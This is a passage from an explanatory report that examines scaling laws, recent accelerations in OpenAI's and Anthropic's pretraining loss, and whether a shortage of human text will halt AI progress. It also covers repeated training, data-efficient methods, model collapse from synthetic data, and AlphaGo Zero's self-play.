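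Better text can shift the scaling curve as much as better programming. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the text were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and improvements in the recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. In the scaling formula, D is the number of tokens regardless of their quality, so replacing poor text with good text can improve a model without changing D.

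These experiments used only about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, which may matter because some methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. It might save 10% of the effort in a small run but provide a compute multiplier of four in a run 100,000 times larger. A method's compute multiplier can therefore depend on the size of the run, and small experiments can miss much of the gain.

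Forecasters usually estimate growth in effective compute by multiplying growth in training compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows roughly 13-fold a year. With Patel and Han's slower figure for algorithmic progress, it grows about eightfold.

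The formula can turn this into a forecast of loss. If developers divide their compute optimally between model size and data, Hoffmann's constants imply that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 30% of the loss above E. The eightfold and 13-fold estimates of yearly growth both imply a reduction of around 30% a year. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown in the sense that, if effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the loss should fall by less each year, because each 30% is taken from a smaller amount.

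They predict it only if effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, though, and the runaway view denies that. Suppose AI systems take over the search for better methods, and each tenfold gain in effective compute takes half as long as the last. Starting from Chinchilla's compute, the loss would develop like this:

| Effective compute | Loss above E | Time for this step | Fall in loss, per year |
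|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.169 | 12 months | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 6 months | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 3 months | 0.14 |

In this example, each step lowers the loss by less than the one before, as the scaling law requires, yet the loss falls faster and faster over time. Eventually it would have to level off near E, even if effective compute became infinite on a definite date. Loss is therefore a poor way to detect a mathematical singularity, though it can show acceleration along the way.

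### From loss to ability

Loss relates to ability much less regularly than it relates to compute and data.

Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, partly because it is an average over all tokens, most of which don't matter much. Suppose one token in every hundred of a mathematical proof is a decisive step, and a model's probability of getting it right rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.022, but a model that almost always failed may now succeed. The same fall could also come from slightly better guesses about punctuation and variable names, which would make no noticeable difference to what the model can do.

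Long tasks make the relationship even more irregular. If a single error makes the whole task fail, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A test that counts only completed tasks would show a sudden jump, even though the underlying improvement was smooth.

Two models can also have about the same loss and very different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which does not affect the base model's loss.

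In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much recent progress is not reflected in the loss. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' own models, but it is evidence that a forecast of loss alone would have missed a large part of the progress.

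### OpenAI's figures

Until late 2026, outsiders had little idea how the loss of the leading companies' models was changing, because companies rarely publish it. On 22 November, Pachocki released OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same collection of OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of training. OpenAI published them to support a safety proposal under which laboratories would agree on limits to the loss and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

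overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each one into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
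| 0.68–0.70 | The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | About 50% |

The step from 40% to 47% looks small compared with the change in what the models could do. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the curve to forecast particular abilities, including those OpenAI expects around 0.7.

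The acceleration attracted the most attention. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the middle of OpenAI's next range would take about three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later rate.

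The factor of seven is imprecise because OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and the second line covers less than a year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, other ways of fitting the trend make the later fall four to ten times as fast. Even a fourfold speedup is large, whereas scaling laws predict a slowdown under steady growth.

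Some critics doubted the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If a new system splits the same program into 190 tokens instead of 200, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. Failing to correct for this could hide progress in the earlier years and make the curve look too flat. It couldn't easily produce the steep fall in 2026, because the change came much earlier.

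Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact. He also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so they might have become better at predicting code in particular. Ivanov's data partly answers this second objection, since the results for downloadable models hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or other text. But Ivanov studied how loss relates to ability in other companies' models, which doesn't rule out that OpenAI's models improved especially on code. The test set was also small, as OpenAI acknowledged. The acceleration is probably real, but measurements on ordinary text would make it much more convincing.

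### Why the fall became steeper

A steeper fall in loss could come from spending much more compute on pretraining, which would move OpenAI along the curve faster, or from finding better methods or better text, which would shift the curve. The published graph can't separate these causes because it plots loss against date, not compute. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Points along a single smooth line would suggest that OpenAI's progress came mostly from more compute, while newer models well below the line through the older ones would point to better methods.

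The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR should have treated this as the default hypothesis. By this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then succeeded with a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime, on a growing stock of chips. gw estimates that Spud came five or six months before GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run of three to four months.

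The record before 2026 fits this account well. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Pretraining improved steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards.

A rough calculation with the scaling law also makes the slow years look stranger than the fast one. If effective compute had grown at the rates forecasters estimated, about 30% of the loss above E would have disappeared each year. E for OpenAI's code is unknown. If it were zero, a model with a loss of 0.9 would have improved by about 0.27 in the first year, and if it were as high as 0.6, by about 0.09. The actual rate before 2026 was 0.022, far below both, while the later rate of 0.156 lies between them. The constants come from a different kind of text, so the exact values are unreliable,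 but they would have to be badly wrong for 0.022 to be a normal rate of progress at a company whose compute and methods were both improving at the usual pace.

gw does not claim that the explanation is certainly right, and it leaves some things open. A backlog should eventually run out. If the fall in loss returns to a slower pace in 2027, that will count in favour of gw's account. If it continues for several more models, a backlog will explain less and less of it. The graph already includes an unreleased OpenAI model with a further drop in loss after GPT-6.2, but one more model is not enough to decide the matter.

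AI's own contribution is another possible cause, and the graph doesn't measure it either. Pachocki expects that pretraining methods could see an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That forecast is not evidence that AI caused the bend of early 2026, which came from models whose development began earlier and from research that, if Brockman's description is right, went back about two years.

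### Anthropic's curve and the missing break

If OpenAI's catching up explains most of the acceleration, other companies' loss curves should not all show the same bend. The only other curve made public so far, Anthropic's, gives this some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, published it on 4 December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their values can't be compared directly.

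Neither simple explanation fits the weaker bend at Anthropic well. If OpenAI had merely been catching up, Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to speed up. If AI had begun to accelerate pretraining everywhere, Anthropic, with similar access to strong models, should probably show the effect about as clearly as OpenAI. The likely cause is a mixture of an industry-wide improvement of uncertain size and a one-off recovery at OpenAI.

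The capability indices add a further puzzle because their timing is almost the reverse of the loss's. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration began in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss barely moved. OpenAI's score rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 152 with GPT-5.2. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change in trend.

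Reinforcement learning explains the first half of this fairly well. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up of 2024 roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around that time in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on those conditions. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's main advance in pretraining during those years, but its ECI score of 137 was below the 142 of o1, a reasoning model that the company had released two months earlier. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought Anthropic's models big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss.

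Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis about the second half in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of intermediate reasoning. A model can improve on benchmarks through the second skill while its loss hardly changes. The balance between the two skills has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use output fairly freely. So scores could rise quickly in 2024 and 2025 because models were learning to use long reasoning. Better pretraining could then have become the main source of gains in 2026, with scores still rising at much the same rate.

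The hypothesis is plausible and fits the example of GPT-4o and o3, but two sources of progress that replace each other at the right moment can explain almost any smooth curve. METR says its notes receive less review than its full reports and do not necessarily express its views. A good test would be to fix the amount of output each model may use. If the hypothesis is right, scores under a tight limit should show a break in 2026 that the ordinary indices don't.

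The combined index may also hide differences between companies. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, argues in a LessWrong thread that the speed-up of 2024 happened at OpenAI and not at Anthropic, whose scores began rising roughly twice as fast only in late 2025. OpenAI led the field during its faster period and Anthropic caught up during its own, so the industry's best score sped up only once. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning at different times. As in gw's account of the loss curve, a new or delayed technique raises one company's pace, and an observer who follows only that company during those months sees what looks like the start of runaway progress.

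### What each view can claim

Supporters of the scaling-law view can point out that pretraining still works, even though OpenAI's flat curve in 2024 and 2025 could easily have suggested that the technique was near its end. The figures also don't contradict the scaling law, because the law is about resources and the figures contain no information about compute. But the simple forecast that steady growth in compute and methods would produce a smooth curve did fail, because OpenAI's progress paused for a long time and then came rapidly.

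The record is the first public example supporting the runaway view in which the quantity developers trust most improved at an increasing rate. But it shows acceleration over less than a year, and a single step up to a faster pace would look the same. The loss figures would be much stronger evidence if later models kept shortening the time between equal gains in effective compute and the companies published how much compute each model used. Outsiders could then calculate the compute multipliers and see whether they were arriving faster, though they would still need to know how much of the research AI had done.

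These figures do not support the data-limit claim. A shortage of text should make the loss flatten even as compute grows, and OpenAI's flat years, from 2023 to 2025, fit that pattern. But the loss then fell faster than before, though the supply of human writing had not suddenly increased. OpenAI got past whatever had held it back by using more compute, better methods, better text or some combination of them.

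## The claim that a shortage of human text will halt progress

OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026, so a shortage of text had evidently not stopped pretraining by then. Supporters of the data-limit claim can reply that the shortage is still to come. Their argument has four premises:

1. Usable human-written text is finite, and developers have nearly used it up.
2. Progress needs ever more of this text.
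3. Better methods cannot make the same text go much further.
4. Data that machines produce cannot replace it.

The conclusion that progress will stop or slow sharply depends on all four premises. If plenty of unused text remained, developers could carry on as before. If models could improve through reinforcement learning or from pictures, running out of text would matter much less. A method that learned twice as much from every page would have the same effect as twice as many pages. If models could write good training material, the supply would grow with compute. If any one premise is false, progress need not halt, although it might still slow down.

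A supporter of the runaway view can accept that human text is nearly used up but deny the other three premises. On the runaway view, AI systems in the self-improvement loop would look for better training methods and new kinds of data, as human researchers do now, but faster. The data-limit claim implies that these systems would fail, however many there were and however capable. So the two positions disagree about whether research can make up for missing text. Refuting the data-limit claim would not establish the runaway view, because AI could get past the shortage and then improve at a steady pace.

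### The stock of text

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They started with the pages that search engines list. Google's index held about 250 billion pages, an average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token took up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they let each figure vary within its margin of error, they got a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

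Much of this text is useless for training. From experiments with filtering, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They then multiplied the remainder by up to five, because a model can learn more from a second or third pass over the same text. Their summary on Epoch AI's website puts the result at about 300 trillion tokens. This figure already includes repetition, so counting repetition again would overstate how long the stock will last.

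The date of exhaustion depends on how fast demand grows. In 2024 the largest known training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest datasets would reach 138 trillion tokens in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. The full model, which also allows for limits on compute, gives the same central date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a small model on more text than the scaling laws recommend, because a small model is cheaper to run. Doing this on a large scale would bring the date forward by about a year.

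Because demand grows so fast, large errors in the estimated stock of text change the projected exhaustion date only slightly. Twice as much text would last about ten months longer, and ten times as much less than three years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens that search engines cannot reach. Using all of it would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate people's privacy.

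Developers have other ways to get human writing, but none is likely to change the date much:

- **Books.** TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026 whose title means "AI companies are snapping up used books in bulk", describes orders of between 1,000 and a million volumes. Even a million books of 100,000 words each would come to only about 0.1 trillion words.
- **Paid writers.** Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.
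- **New web pages.** These add less human text than their number suggests. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports a finding by the Pew Research Center that over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

Some existing text is also becoming harder to get. Between 2023 and 2024, site owners shut AI companies out of a quarter of high-quality data sources, according to a Data Provenance Initiative study reported in Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells*.

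The first version of the estimate gives reason to doubt such dates. It projected that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, but progress did not halt that year, partly because developers learned to make good training data from ordinary web pages. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which carefully filtered web text worked better than curated collections. The amount of usable text therefore depends on how well developers can filter it, which improves with research.

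Epoch's range was still the standard one in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated it but cautioned that it rests on certain assumptions. In November, a panel of experts convened by Stanford University went further. According to Constantin (2026) in the *Stanford AI100 report*, it thinks scaling is already running short of new, high-quality data and expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

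Nobody outside the companies can check how much text is left, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their datasets. If the old trend has continued, the largest dataset in 2026 has about 58 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the adjusted stock. On this trend, developers will use up public human text within a few years, but little direct evidence supports the claim that they had already done so by 2026. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* objects to that claim on other grounds, arguing that almost all models have drawn on the public web and left most other data untouched.

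### Peak data and the need for more text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the best-known statement about the shortage in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data". CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* quotes his conclusion that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end".

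Sutskever did not forecast a halt. McKay's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that he expected AI systems to become agents that reason and are harder to predict than existing models. In a press article that Low (2024) reposted, he also said that existing data could still take AI further. So he accepted that text was running out but denied that progress required ever more of it. The comparison with fossil fuel is also misleading in one respect because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* points out, people can copy data files, whereas burned oil is gone.

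His forecast about reasoning was good, although pretraining did not end. Reasoning models became a major source of progress, and their training depends heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of answering and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Their separate effects are hard to measure, but none of them requires more human text.

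Reinforcement learning also spread beyond tasks with simple answers. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says in an interview (thetranscriptdesk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) that the first reasoning models learned mainly from mathematics and coding problems with a verifier. OpenAI then adapted the same tools to messier work, such as everyday programming. Dubois gives this as one of three reasons why progress felt faster in 2026. The others are that the models had become reliable enough to use and that OpenAI's staff were using them to build the next ones.

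A lack of chips explains the pause in the growth of pretraining at least as well as a lack of text does, and it fits better with the rapid improvement that followed. A supporter of the data-limit claim could answer that companies turned to reinforcement learning because pretraining had run out of text. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, gives a different explanation for what it calls a pause, not a halt. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for around three months. A run with a hundred times as much compute would have needed about 800,000 newer chips for months, and OpenAI had only about 500,000 chips for everything it did. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

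Other kinds of data can replace some text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) mixed Python code into the training text and found that it could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all the images on the web were worth about 300 trillion text tokens and all the video about 1,350 trillion, which they concluded was too little to prevent a bottleneck. Scientific instruments produce far more data. One forecast was that genomics alone would add 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, though training on DNA might teach a model very little about unrelated subjects such as law.

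In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that reinforcement learning eased the shortage of human text only temporarily, because it relied on free mathematics and coding tasks that people had put online, and the hard ones are running out too. Data suppliers already earn about $7 billion a year from AI companies, and willdepue expects those companies to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. If willdepue is right, progress does not require ever more human text, but it may well require a steady supply of new data of some kind.

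### Learning more from the same text

The simplest way to make text go further is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with more than 400 models, the largest with about nine billion weights. One of their largest models trained for four epochs, or full passes over the dataset, on 44 billion tokens. Another of the same size trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher, although its dataset was a quarter the size.

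Further passes help less and less. The researchers fitted a formula in which U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

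According to the formula, 16 passes are worth about ten times the original text, and further repetition can never raise that above 16 times the original. Real training can do worse than the formula predicts. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise because the models were overfitting, or memorising their training text instead of learning patterns that also apply to new text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the limit more closely, using small models with 23 million to 361 million weights. A token in the second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when there were about 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten passes when there were 300. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare, the model trained on repeated text did worse than one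 that had seen the same text only once.

Chai and Xiong's results also show what a data limit would look like. For 500 million different tokens, their formula predicts that the best model has 164 million weights and is trained on the text about five times. Additional compute then makes the result worse, whether it goes to a larger model or to more passes over the text. If every training method behaved like this, the data-limit claim would be right about pretraining. But Chai and Xiong deliberately used the same training recipe throughout, so they found the limit of that recipe.

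In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) changed the standard training recipe. They pointed out that pretraining compute was growing fourfold a year and web text by only 3%, and asked what developers should do with plenty of compute but a fixed amount of text. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens. With the standard recipe, the loss eventually rose as they added passes over the text or weights to the model, much as in Chai and Xiong's experiments.

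They then made two changes, both old ideas. The first was much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models did better again. The second was to train several models separately, from different random starting points, and average their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, works because each model learns somewhat different things from the same text.

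| Recipe | Lowest loss from 200 million tokens | Text that the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | About 460 million |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | About 1 billion |

The last two losses are estimates for models and ensembles of unlimited size. By these estimates, the best recipe would match the standard recipe trained on about 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion weights each, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much. The standard recipe already included repeated passes over the text, so these gains were in addition to any from repetition.

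In a second experiment, the researchers gave an existing model further training on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the dataset with the usual settings averaged 39.2%. Part of the improvement came from better settings, which suggests developers had been wasting a lot of their data.

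Ensembles need a great deal of compute. Under Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million weights, and the five-model ensemble had 700 times as many. A developer whose compute grew fourfold a year would need almost five years to get 700 times as much. The finished system need not be so large, because Kim and colleagues transferred most of the benefit to a single small model by training it partly on text the ensemble had generated. The bigger uncertainty is whether the fivefold gain would persist with more text. Their trends suggest it would, but they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, and leading developers use tens of trillions.

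Other researchers have tried changing what the model has to predict. A diffusion language model learns to fill in words hidden at random, instead of predicting the next one. Each pass hides different words, so one page provides many different training examples. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained one on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes, and it overtook a standard model with matched settings. In their most striking example, a model trained on only a billion tokens of text scored over 33% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but guessing among the four answers to each question would score 25%.

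*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) likewise found that diffusion models do better when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. However, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens and finds that standard models can match it with similar techniques. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random hiding to standard training and got a useful but small gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

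Work on the problem increased in 2026. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark called slowrun, which gives researchers 100 million tokens and almost unlimited compute. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports a design that applies the same weights several times in a row, so a model can do more calculation without having more weights to memorise with. The design improved results with both 10 million and 100 million words.

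These experiments are good evidence that better methods can get much more out of the same text. Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while it was free, so some fairly easy gains probably remain. According to willdepue, a person may also need only one textbook where a model needs the equivalent of hundreds. This suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, although people start with brains shaped by evolution and with experience of the physical world.

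But if the need for text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a method that makes text go five times as far delays the shortage by less than two years. To postpone it indefinitely, researchers would have to make training about 2.4 times as data-efficient every year. Villalobos and colleagues, who made the best-known forecast of exhaustion, think something like this is possible. The compute needed for a given result has been falling by more than half each year, partly because methods use data better, but nobody knows how large that part is. The team expects AI to get past the shortage through better data efficiency, learning from other kinds of data, and training data that models generate.

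### Fields where data is scarce

The data-limit claim is most defensible when applied to particular fields. As willdepue argues, AI does worst where little of the relevant information is on the web because it is private, expensive or unrecorded. Examples include a firm's undocumented procedures and an experienced worker's practical knowledge. Better methods can extract more from a text, but they cannot recover an unrecorded fact that does not follow from anything else. In willdepue's view, leading models would be as good at accounting, many medical tasks and legal advice as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good data for those fields.

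Companies can buy some of the missing data or record it as people use AI at work. A reader of the essay replied that most large firms would refuse to share information that gives them an advantage over competitors. The reader suggested that models instead learn on the job, inside each firm, without sending anything back to the developer. This would solve the problem for individual firms, but the next general model would not benefit from what each copy had learned.

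The amount of available text also varies greatly between languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues give 100 million tokens as a realistic order of magnitude for the good text available in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Experiments on tiny datasets are directly relevant to languages with so little text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites evidence that good text in one language can partly replace missing text in another.

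A shortage of text does not always hold a field back. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code and mathematics among the fields that are acutely short of data, along with medicine and languages other than English. Yet AI has advanced most in code and mathematics. In both, a verifier can check a model's attempts, so developers can use reinforcement learning to make up for missing examples. Medicine and law have few such checks, so it is hard to tell how much of AI's weakness there comes from missing data and how much from the lack of a way to grade answers.

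This version of the claim could be true without seriously threatening the self-improvement loop. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments whose results a computer can measure, and the laboratories own the records of their past work. A shortage of medical records would not stop AI systems from improving their successors' training methods, but it could delay the use of those successors in medicine, because someone would still have to collect the data that even a much better model would need.

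## Training data that models make for themselves

Developers who run short of human text can have models write more. The data-limit argument depends on the assumption that this synthetic data cannot replace human writing. One reason to believe this is that, apart from random variation and mistakes, everything in a model's output comes from what it has already learned. Training the next model on that output should therefore teach it nothing new, and may pass on the mistakes.

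### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost information about the original data, an effect the researchers called model collapse.

Suppose one sentence in a thousand of the original text is about a rare disease, and the first model learns this frequency perfectly. A developer then has it write 1,000 sentences to train a second model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the second model never writes about the disease, and neither does any later generation trained on its output. If two sentences happen to mention the disease, the second model writes about it twice as often as the first. Frequencies drift like this in every generation, and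 rare topics disappear first because they start closest to zero.

Two other kinds of error can make this worse. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best weights. But Shumailov and colleagues show that sampling alone is enough to cause it. If the process continues long enough, the models produce only one thing.

The researchers tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Further training on Wikipedia articles cut its perplexity on such text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each 64-token passage from these articles, had it write the next 64 tokens, and trained the next generation of the model on the result. Later generations that saw no original text got worse at predicting real articles. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, the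 decline was minor. The set-up also made collapse more likely, because the model wrote its text with beam search, which favours the most probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones.

Collapse can also be very slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that, in a simple model of word frequencies, the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. In a dataset of trillions of tokens, common words and facts last for a very long time, but a fact that occurs only a few times could disappear within a few generations.

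### Keeping the human data

Developers have no reason to throw away their human text when they add synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old text with adding to it, using language models with 9 million to 125 million weights and a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger amount of text does not explain the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew just as fast still got worse, though more slowly.

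They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error.

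The evidence since then is mixed. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which adding synthetic data to real data kept the error bounded, though a bounded error can still be larger than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating too much synthetic data produces a worse model than using real data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which even a small share of synthetic data did harm. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with images of faces, the error rose slowly even though the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. According to research described in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), languages with little text may suffer first because they occupy the rare parts of the data.

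Model collapse is therefore a real risk for developers who train on unselected output, but it is mostly avoidable. Avoiding it only keeps a model from getting worse. To learn more than people taught it, a model needs data better than its typical output.

### Where new information comes from

One way for models to make better training data is to check their output against something outside the model that can separate good from bad. The rules of a game determine who won, a software test shows whether a program works, and an experiment shows whether a new alloy is strong. If a model makes a hundred attempts and a test identifies the three that succeeded, those three are better training data than the full hundred.

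Extra computation is another source of training data. The rules of Go are simple and determine the best move in every position, but they don't state that move directly. A program can work through thousands of possible continuations to get an answer it did not have before. A model trained on such answers can later give them almost immediately.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, used both sources and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a neural network whose weights were random and repeated the following steps:

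1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore the position, with 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. It usually finds a much stronger move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities become more like the search's choices and its estimates match the actual winners.
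5. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had trained for months and had learned partly from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

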